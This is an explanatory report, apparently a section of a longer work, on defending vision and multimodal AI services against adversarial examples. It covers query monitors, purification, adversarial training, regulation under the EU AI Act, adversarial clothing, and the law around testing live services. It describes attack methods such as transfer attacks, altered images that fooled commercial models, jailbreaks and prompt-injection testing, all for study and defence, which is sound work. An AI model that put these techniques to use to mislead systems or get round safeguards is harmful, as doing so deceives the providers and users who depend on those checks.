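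Honest customers also send near-copies, such as a security camera that may send almost the same picture every few seconds. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* adds a second check that looks at how the model's scores change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores, while the scores for camera stills should vary independently. With this check, the false-alarm rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier monitor, and the detection rate rose from 97% to 100%.

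Providers can't completely eliminate false alarms by tuning their monitors. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of monitors.

Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up. Suppose a service receives 10 million innocent requests a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

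10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

If attackers send another 1,000 requests and the detector catches them all, only one flag in eleven is correct. A provider that suspended every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. Checking the flags by hand would take about 183 hours at a minute each. The automatic response therefore has to be mild, such as a CAPTCHA or a slower answer, and the provider should suspend an account only after a careful check.

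Large volumes of innocent traffic also make attacks harder to find. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor for a related problem, AI agents that spread a cyberattack over many conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, it caught 65.8% of the misuse, compared with 55% for a standard monitor. It did much better with a tenth as much background traffic.

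Query monitors cannot detect a transfer attack, because the attacker does all the searching on their own computer and the near-copies never reach the service. The service receives one picture and has nothing similar in its history to compare it with. The account penalties don't help either, because an attacker whose first upload succeeds never triggers a flag. A defence against transfer attacks therefore has to work on a single picture.

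### Cleaning and randomising the input

A provider can compress or smooth every picture before it reaches the model, or pass it through a small model trained to undo alterations. If the cleaning is always the same, an attacker can account for it, just as they can for resizing and compression. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *PuriDefense* that cleaning that shrinks the differences between pictures can even speed up a query-based attack.

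Random cleaning makes each answer less informative. Suppose a small change to a picture lowers its score by 0.01, but the cleaning typically moves the score up or down by 0.05. The attacker would have to repeat the query about 25 times and average the scores just to reduce the noise to the size of the effect. The repeated queries also make the attack easier for a query monitor to detect.

Guo and colleagues' system divides each picture into patches and cleans each patch with a model that it picks at random from a pool. They tested several defences on small pictures, using a strong attack that could see the model's scores and send 2,500 queries per picture:

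| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.9% |
| Fixed smoothing | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Fixed cleaning model | 86.3% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 77.1% | 60.5% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 67.8% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 85.5% | 67.3% |
| PuriDefense and training on adversarial examples | 84.6% | 78.7% |

In the table, PuriDefense's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 10.7 percentage points lower than the undefended model's, though Guo and colleagues call the two comparable. For a service handling 10 million pictures a day, that would mean about a million extra mistakes daily. The researchers report little loss on larger photographs, which are closer to what most services receive. PuriDefense needs a moderate amount of computing, which doesn't grow with the number of cleaning models in the pool.

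Adding random noise to pictures may also help protect multimodal models. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested this on LLaVA, an open model, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. Under attack, the model went from near-total failure to performing about as well as models specially trained to resist attacks, and it lost little ordinary performance. The noise seems to work because the attacker's perturbation pushes the model's internal representation of a picture into an unstable position. Adding noise moved the representation back towards that of the original picture, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction.

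Adding noise still helped when the attacker planned for it, but not when an attacker with full knowledge designed the whole attack around the defence. It takes so little compute that providers of closed models should probably try it, though they would also need to test it against transfer attacks.

### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, a developer trains the model on adversarial examples as well as, or instead of, ordinary inputs. Write θ for the model's parameters, L for its error on a picture x with correct answer y, and d for a perturbation no larger than ε. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average, over all the training pictures, of

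max L(θ, x + d, y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The software repeatedly searches for the most harmful small change and then adjusts the model to handle it. This search accounts for much of the extra computing that robust models need.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, tried a narrower goal. They reasoned that a provider can keep its parameters secret and use other defences against repeated queries, which leaves transfer attacks from public models as the easiest route. They therefore trained a model only on examples prepared on a few public models. These are their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

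| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best earlier adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The last column is the worst result from 264 attacks, which combined 24 public models with 11 methods. PubDef had trained on three of those models and one method, so it coped well with attacks it had not seen. It was also cheaper. If one pass through the data takes time T with ordinary adversarial training, 50 passes take 50T. PubDef takes 16T to prepare its examples and 0.2T per pass:

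16T + 50 × 0.2T = 26T

PubDef protects against only a narrow range of attacks, though. An attacker who has the model's parameters can reduce its accuracy to zero, and a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute model that PubDef wasn't trained against. It also does badly against repeated queries. On small images, an attack with 1,000 queries cut its accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise raised that to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to 88.9%. Transfer attacks have improved a great deal since 2023, so a provider would need to retest PubDef against current ones.

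Multimodal models are harder to train this way. Malik and colleagues built several versions of LLaVA and measured how often each correctly answered questions about pictures, first without an attack and then under a strong attack with full access to the model:

| Version | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, then adversarial training of the model | 36.5% | 0% |
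| Encoder adjusted to resist attacks but kept close to the original | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained on adversarial examples from the start, at large scale | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Large-scale encoder, then adversarial training of the language side | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training made the ordinary version of LLaVA worse and did not protect it. The training helped only when the encoder was already robust, so a provider may have to replace the encoder and retrain the model around it, which is much more work than adding a filter. Even the best version lost nearly two-fifths of its accuracy under attack, though an attacker without access to the model's parameters would probably do less damage. LLaVA is also far smaller than the leading commercial models.

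A simpler defense is to warn the model in its instructions that the picture may have been tampered with. This helped ordinary versions of the model only marginally against the strong attack, and more reasoning has not helped commercial models much either.

Commercial models still seem to lack strong protection. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a basic transfer method from 2016 and succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. They also argue that even a model that resists 95% of attempts may not be safe enough, because an attacker can keep trying with different pictures. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 51% after 14 attempts and about 90% after 45.

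### Returning less information

A provider can hide the model's scores, round them or add noise to them. This adds almost nothing to running costs and can slow a query-based attack considerably. In Guo and colleagues' tests on an undefended model, an attack that used scores cut accuracy to 0.9% with 2,500 queries, while a well-known attack that used only labels left it at 72.6%. Hiding scores doesn't weaken the provider's own monitoring, which can still use them.

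Hiding confidence scores protects a service less than it did in 2018, because label-only attacks now need far fewer queries. It also does nothing against a transfer attack that works the first time, and it inconveniences honest customers who use the scores to set their own thresholds.

### Comparing independent sources

A service can send each picture to two models and check any disagreement, but this helps less when the same pictures fool both. If an alteration fools each model 60% of the time, it fools both 36% of the time when the failures are independent, and 60% of the time when the same pictures fool both. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since a single altered picture has misled six commercial models at once. The second model also adds to the computing bill, and the two will sometimes disagree about ordinary pictures. If they do so 2% of the time, a service with 10 million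 pictures a day has 200,000 disagreements to resolve daily.

The check is more useful if it draws on different information. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of a $50 watch so that ChatGPT would mistake it for a Rolex, and ChatGPT then recommended it over a $440 watch. A shopping assistant that compared the picture with the seller's stated brand and price might have detected the mismatch. Text inside a picture can help too. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested, probably because the models could still read the headline.

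Providers of image generators can also check the finished pictures. OpenAI screens requests before they reach the generator, and its safety document for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a separate model that reviews both the pictures going in and the pictures coming out. Reviewing the output could help a lot against adversarial examples, because the finished picture is new and the perturbation may not have survived in it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini 3 image model refused to edit the unaltered photographs of public figures but accepted 86 of 100 altered ones. Most of the finished pictures that the researchers inspected still clearly showed the real person, so a second check could catch a face that the first one missed.

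### Human review

Human reviewers are a good last check, but they are expensive and, as with image matching, they normally don't see pictures that the software has passed.

A provider can partly close this gap by having people check a random sample of approved pictures. If it approves 10 million pictures a day, checking 0.1% of them means 10,000 daily reviews. That sample would have about a 73% chance of including at least one picture from a campaign of 1,325, the size of the largest in the Chinese study of altered advertisements. A single abusive photograph would have only a one in a thousand chance of being checked. User reports are a better safeguard in that case, if the platform responds quickly and the reviewer looks at the picture itself instead of the model's description of it.

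### What providers publish about their own tests

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This tests how the model responds to pictures it can read properly, so a model could get a perfect score and still mistake an altered picture of a weapon for a kitchen utensil.

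OpenAI's tests of prompt injection are a better model for reporting. The company Gray Swan supplied 1,810 attacks and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's card for the older GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, while Anthropic had published rates for four kinds of agent. Reporting on prompt injection has therefore improved quickly. Providers could report tests of altered pictures and sound in the same way, and rates for repeated attempts would be especially useful there because attackers can retry so easily.

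OpenAI has also tested a whole product, using prompts designed to make its GPT-Image-2.5 models produce forbidden pictures and counting how many its safety system blocked. A similar test with altered uploads would show customers how much protection the layers around the model add.

Outside evaluations can have the same gap. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested how well commercial models resist harmful requests that combine pictures and text. GPT-5.2 responded safely 97.24% of the time in the adversarial tests, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one set. These attacks were jailbreaks, often using role-play or complicated formatting. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, still misread many altered pictures in the transfer tests. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can't fix that, because the wrong answers come from misreading the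 picture.

### Matching the defence to the harm

A firm can decide how much checking it needs by comparing the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. If a check costs C and has a probability q of preventing an error that would do harm H, it is worth doing when

qH > C

A $1 check on a $5,000 insurance claim saves money if it prevents more than one wrong payment per 5,000 claims. The same check would never be worth $1 on a holiday photograph, where a wrong label might waste a few seconds of the user's time. For a photo library, rate limits and hidden scores are probably enough.

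A product that gives advice needs more, because users may act on a confident answer based on a misread picture. One inexpensive step is to have the model describe what it sees along with its verdict. When Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out shoes, Grok recommended them but called them Air Jordans, and an attentive buyer would have noticed the mistake. Not every user is attentive, so this is a poor safeguard for medical advice. A product that gives medical advice should rely on something like the medicine's barcode instead of a photograph of the box.

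Account penalties and query monitoring are suited to stopping bulk abuse of content filters, but not to stopping someone with a single picture and a transfer attack. A vendor whose filter serves many sites therefore has good reason to pay for a more robust model as well.

When a system can spend money or move objects, the firm should assume that the model will sometimes misread its input, and should limit what the system can do as a result. OpenAI tested a policy that tells its agents when to ask for the user's approval. In deliberately difficult office tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Those tasks did not involve altered pictures. If an altered picture makes the agent misidentify a product, a question like "Buy the Rolex?" just repeats the mistake to the user. The request for approval should therefore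 show the seller's name, the product's model and the price, taken directly from the listing.

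## What laws and standards ask of providers

Providers mostly decide for themselves how much protection to build, because few laws mention adversarial examples. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which lists them among the attacks that certain AI systems must resist. Neither the Act nor the main voluntary standards set a maximum success rate for attacks, so each provider has to justify its own level of protection.

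### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The Act places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also withstand outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that include adversarial examples and data poisoning.

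Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers much more than making a model robust. It also covers detecting attacks, which a query monitor can do, and responding to them, for example by suspending an account. It allows providers to achieve robustness through backups or fail-safe plans, and calls for security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider could therefore probably comply with a model that attackers can fool, as long as the rest of the product limits the harm.

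The wording of Article 15 leaves a gap in measurement because it tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but mentions adversarial examples in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness to accidental changes, such as a shift in the kind of data a system receives, from robustness to deliberate ones. Benchmarks for accidental changes would reveal little about how well a system resists attacks.

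Providers must also keep a technical file with their test reports, and Article 13 requires them to tell customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. The compliance guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns these duties into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could answer yes even if its product did badly, so customers should ask for the results.

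### Which products it covers, and when

Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the start date (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to give companies access to technical standards before they had to comply.

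Most of the services that researchers have attacked fall outside Article 15. This table applies the Act's 2024 lists of high-risk uses, with the new dates from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, to some examples:

| Product | Does Article 15 apply? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition that police use to identify people in a crowd | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that screens job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
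| AI in a medical device that needs outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| A bank's check that a caller's voice matches the customer's | Generally no, because the biometrics category leaves out systems that only confirm a claimed identity | None |
| A photo-labelling service or a website's content filter | No, unless it is part of a listed use | None |
| A car's sign reader | Not directly, because vehicles have their own rules | None |

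The treatment of the bank's voice check is odd from a security point of view, because a fraudster could gain more by fooling it than by fooling most systems on the list. However, EU payment law requires a second authentication factor for most online payments, which probably protects customers better than a more robust voice model would.

Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only after their design changes significantly. That could leave some products exposed for years, since attacks keep improving even when a model stays the same.

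### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties are separate from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because someone could use it in a high-risk product.

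These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

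In Article 55, "adversarial testing" means deliberately looking for behaviour that could cause systemic risks, such as helping someone make a weapon. The testing need not include altered pictures. The cybersecurity duty is mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it, and those protections do little against a transfer attack. A provider could probably meet both duties even if its model described an altered picture of a dog as a street market.

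If another company builds that model into a high-risk product, Article 15 applies to the company selling the product. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs. A seller that can't retrain the model should use that agreement to get test results for altered inputs.

### Voluntary standards

Outside the EU, most guidance is voluntary. NIST's 2025 guide by Vassilev and colleagues gives governments and companies a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code's 13 principles into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN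 304 223.

| Document | What a provider would do | What it would record | Maximum attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Identify possible attacks and weigh the known defences | Nothing specific | None |
| NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile | Choose priorities for securing its AI systems | Its current and intended security outcomes | None |
| UK code of practice | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, put controls on its API, and test it before release | Threats, design decisions and system activity | None |
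| ETSI EN 304 223 | Broadly the same as under the UK code | Broadly the same, as evidence for customers or auditors | None |

The UK code gives rate limits as an example of an API control, but they don't stop transfer attacks. Following the ETSI standard does not prove compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's standards.

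Voluntary standards can carry legal weight if a court uses them to decide whether a company took reasonable care. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) recommended that researchers develop benchmarks for attacks and defences, partly to help set that standard of care. It also recommended logging and plans for responding to attacks. The UK code and the ETSI standard include logging and incident plans, but neither has a benchmark that would let a court compare two providers.

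### Medical devices and vehicles

In the US, the maker of an internet-connected medical device has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists model evasion, which includes adversarial examples, among the threats to consider. The draft asks for evidence that the maker has controlled the risks but sets no minimum level of robustness.

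The EU applies UN Regulation No. 155 to cars. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protections and obtain approval before sale. The regulation does not specify how well a vehicle must perform when road signs have been altered. This could change, because the AI Act requires the Commission to take requirements like those of Article 15 into account when it writes future vehicle rules. US manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the federal government's cybersecurity guidance for cars is voluntary.

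### Why a pass mark is hard to set

An inspector could test a model against known attacks, but the result might soon be out of date. By October 2026, the newest attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded about three times as often as a 2025 method, so a certificate based on the older method would have greatly understated the model's vulnerability.

The alternative is a mathematical proof. In one well-known method, randomised smoothing, the provider adds random noise to many copies of a picture and uses the most common label. Write σ for the size of the noise, p for the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. No alteration with a Euclidean size below

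R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the final label. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, R is about 0.58.

That guarantee holds, but only for small changes. If a change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of the colour picture in the first worked example, the guarantee covers about 0.0015 per value, less than half a brightness step. The deliberate change in that example was 0.01 per value, a total size of 3.9. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and alters each value there by 0.5 makes a change of total size about 19. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the model less accurate.

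Requiring robust models would still have advantages. Outsiders can test a model through its API more easily than they can check a provider's description of its whole product. The rule could also reach a vendor whose filter serves thousands of websites that can't repair the model themselves. But it would make many products that nobody attacks less accurate, and providers might train their models to pass the official test without making them much harder to fool in other ways.

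Risk-based rules avoid those costs. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting human oversight, technical robustness and other controls to the level of risk. RAND, an American research organisation, argues in a study of military AI that defence officials should judge attacks by whether an enemy could realistically carry them out. RAND adds that combining different sensors and image resolutions can reduce the danger.

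This approach is weak because a provider can list many safeguards that all fail together, such as two models checking the same altered picture. A better rule might let the provider choose its defences but require regular tests of the complete product against current attacks, with published success rates for single and repeated attempts. Customers could then compare those rates, and the rule would not need a fixed pass mark, which would soon go out of date.

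### When robustness helps surveillance

Civil-liberties advocates object to making some systems harder to fool. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops the robber from hiding also stops the protester. They give the example of photographers at protests, who could alter their pictures before posting them so that software can't identify the people shown.

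Albert and colleagues also warn of an arms race. If protesters wear masks, a government may buy software that can recognise covered faces. If protesters switch to adversarial clothing or glasses, the government may add defences against those, and eventually identify people by their irises or the way they walk. Each step could make surveillance more intrusive. They call the scenario "not-so-hypothetical", but it is an illustration, not a record of events.

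Researchers may overlook this because they tend to assume that more robustness is better. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined the impact statements that adversarial machine learning researchers wrote for NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. Most of the statements treated greater security as a benefit regardless of who used the system.

From December 2027, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require the face recognition systems that European police use on crowds to resist adversarial examples, with no exception for people trying to protect their privacy. It also covers confidentiality attacks, some of which Albert and colleagues want researchers to be able to use, for example to find out whether a company trained its model on someone's photograph.

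### The noRecognition project

In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that prints patterns on clothing to stop camera software from detecting the wearer. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he wants to let people "opt out of being tracked", and that he had felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track the participants. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that by 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 towards a goal of $5,000.

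The evidence that the clothing works is much weaker. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that Swearingen ran 31.7 million tests, but they were digital. He said he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. Wearers would need such a pattern because they don't know which software each camera runs.

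In the first public test, Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, which sells licence-plate readers. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective, but one car passing one camera provides little evidence about whether the pattern would work on a shirt that bends as its wearer walks.

Even the simulated results are modest for someone who has to avoid many cameras. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026) gives a figure of 148 non-detections in 240 simulated trials, or 61.7%, against software taken from a commercial camera. If a person passes five such cameras and each independently has a 61.7% chance of missing them, the chance that all five do is

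0.617⁵ ≈ 9%

The cameras' mistakes would not be fully independent, so the true chance could be higher. But fabric folds and distance blurs fine detail, which would lower the chance. In *Project noRecognition*, Paganini (2026) also describes significant gaps between simulation and real use.

Hiding a body from a person detector doesn't necessarily hide the face from face recognition. The two are different problems, according to the notes for Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with Swearingen. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises in real life in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* and concluded that research on digital perturbations doesn't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

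Bruce Schneier, who made the civil-liberties argument with Albert in 2020, worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) that adversarial clothing is "mostly security theater". He says that even a tested garment could stop working when the software changes, and he doesn't want people to rely on it by mistake. A protester who trusts a shirt that doesn't work may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

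People also worry that criminals will use the clothing. Swearingen answers in Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) that criminals can already wear masks. That is a fair point about bank robbers, but a mask attracts attention in places where a patterned shirt might not.

Adversarial clothing is too unreliable to justify leaving medical devices or border checks easy to fool. Legal limits on who may use face recognition protect people better, because they also cover those who have never heard of such clothing. The AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions, but many countries have no such law. For those countries, Albert and colleagues propose that vendors refuse to help abusive governments harden their systems against protesters. They admit that similar voluntary commitments have had limited success in stopping authoritarian governments from misusing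 commercial spyware.

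## Testing live services: permission, disclosure and publication

Few laws require providers to publish how often altered inputs fool their products, so most public evidence comes from outsiders' own tests. A tester without an agreement with the provider could lose their account, be sued for breaking the terms of service or, in the worst case, be prosecuted for hacking. If the test succeeds, the tester must also decide whom to tell and how much to publish about a weakness the provider may be unable to fix.

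### What outside testers risk

The most likely penalty is a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) notes that this may keep many researchers from testing at all, because they need the same accounts for other work. Meta's Llama models are popular with testers partly because anyone can download and test them without an account. The risk of losing an account pushes research towards open models, although attack success rates on those models have been poor predictors of the rates on commercial products.

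The legal risk in the US comes mainly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. It forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and injured companies can sue.

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, applied the Act to a paying customer of an image-recognition service. US appeals courts disagreed at the time about what "exceeds authorized access" meant. Some required the user to get past a technical barrier, while others also counted using a system for an improper purpose, such as one that broke its terms. These are some of the conclusions:

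| What the tester does | Unauthorised access (narrow reading) | Unauthorised access (broad reading) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends altered inputs to get a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Copies the model by querying it | No | Possible | No |
| Makes the model do an unintended task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisons the training data | No | Possible | Yes |

The first row is clear because an altered picture does not get past any barrier or delete anything. But the "no" under the broad reading depends on the service's terms. Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed terms modelled on Google's, which banned reverse engineering and disruption but not misleading inputs. Training a substitute model on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did, is closer to the second row. A transfer attack prepared entirely on public models avoids that problem.

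In 2021 the US Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, which involved a police officer who was paid to search a police database. The Court asked whether the "gates" to that part of the system were up or down, meaning whether he was allowed to access it at all. It left open whether limits set by a contract could also count under this test.

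Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some attacks on AI break the law. On this view, a chatbot's content restrictions are a barrier in code, and someone who deliberately gets round them gains unauthorised access, much like someone who tricks a database into revealing restricted records. The argument could cover an altered picture that jailbreaks a chatbot. It hardly fits an attack that makes a labelling service mistake a dog for a market, because the service was not withholding anything. The database comparison also seems weak, because a database attack exposes existing records, while a jailbroken chatbot usually writes something new.

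In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a tester must be looking for a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make products like the one tested safer. Violating a website's terms is not by itself enough for a charge. Xiao and Sellars (2025) judge in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the long-standing legal risks are now better understood and in some respects much improved.

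The policy does not affect civil lawsuits under the Act, as a legal summary on Mondaq points out, so a provider can sue even where a prosecutor would not bring charges. It also may not cover all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a test for biased labels might not count as a search for a security flaw.

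Since 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities without an organisation's consent if they mean no harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly report what they find to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They need the centre's agreement before they publish. A Belgian tester therefore has firmer protection than an American one but less freedom to publish, and the Belgian law is no defence in an American court.

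Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that strict terms of service deter honest researchers but not criminals, who ignore them. That seems right, and it is the main reason to give honest researchers clearer permission to test live services.

### Safe harbours for AI testing

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. The 2024 proposal asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that companies implicitly threaten to ban researchers who expose safety flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection.

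In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard terms that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some restrictive terms, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. A shop whose assistant runs on another firm's model could therefore permit tests of its own app but not of that model.

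There is little public evidence of adoption. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and a company that is a HackerOne customer, as Anthropic is, has not necessarily accepted the AI terms. Even the older safe harbour for ordinary security research, which dates from 2022, appeared in only 171 of the 590 programmes (29%) that pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) covered in May.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked beyond HackerOne to 264 companies that sell AI products. It found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the other 120. About 54 companies, or a fifth of the sample, therefore had such a clause.

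The leading developers also set their own rules. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic supports testers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing and to do only what is needed to prove a vulnerability. OpenAI selects the members of a network of outside testers and decides which of them to commission. Invited testers have permission to test, but the company chooses what they examine.

Some tests remain illegal even if the company permits them. Providers cannot waive the criminal law on possessing child abuse images, so outsiders can barely test the filters meant to detect them.

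### A weakness without a version or a patch

In ordinary disclosure, a researcher finds a flaw in a program and tells the vendor privately. The vendor releases a fixed version, the researcher publishes, and customers update. Adversarial examples fit this process badly. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that helps coordinate disclosures, showed this in March 2020 when it issued a note on the problem as a whole.

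The note covers neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC wrote that any such classifier has adversarial examples within an "arbitrary" limit on the size of the change. This is too strong if it means any limit, however small, because a small enough change usually won't alter the label. The claim does hold for the small changes that attackers use.

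CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out, and ordinary layers of security around the model. It notified no vendors because the problem was not specific to any product. The note's severity score is 0 only because the fields used to calculate it are blank. Companies that read the note had no version number to check and no update to install, but they had good reason to ask what else in their products would catch a wrong answer.

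Eleven days later, the US National Vulnerability Database published an entry about Proofpoint's email filter. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the filter put its scores in email headers, so outsiders could collect them, build a copy of the model and learn to write emails that scored well. The entry names the product, gives 8 September 2019 as the last affected date and links to the vendor's advisory. Proofpoint could close that route by hiding the scores, even if the classifier remained easy to fool in other ways.

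MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a more recent case, a flaw in Windows Hello (Microsoft's system for signing in to a computer) that let an attacker at the device pass a recognition check with an adversarial input. Microsoft issued an advisory and a patch, so ordinary disclosure can work for adversarial examples when they defeat a specific security check in a specific product.

### What the CVE catalogue and bug bounties accept

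Both product entries belong to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier so companies can track it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's susceptibility to adversarial examples should not get an identifier, because identifiers are useful when they help people find and fix a specific flaw, and this weakness affects models in general. NVIDIA would instead assign identifiers to applications that fail to control access or detect malicious queries, and possibly to models that someone has deliberately poisoned.

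The people who run the catalogue tend toward the same view. In October 2025 a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The group's draft guidance focused on prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum in July on a different problem, the growing number of software flaws that AI discovers.

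NVIDIA's argument is convincing for a model on its own, but it could leave nobody responsible. When a model misreads a picture, the application's maker can blame the model, and the model's maker can say the application should not have relied on its output. Query monitoring, one of the protections NVIDIA mentions, also misses transfer attacks.

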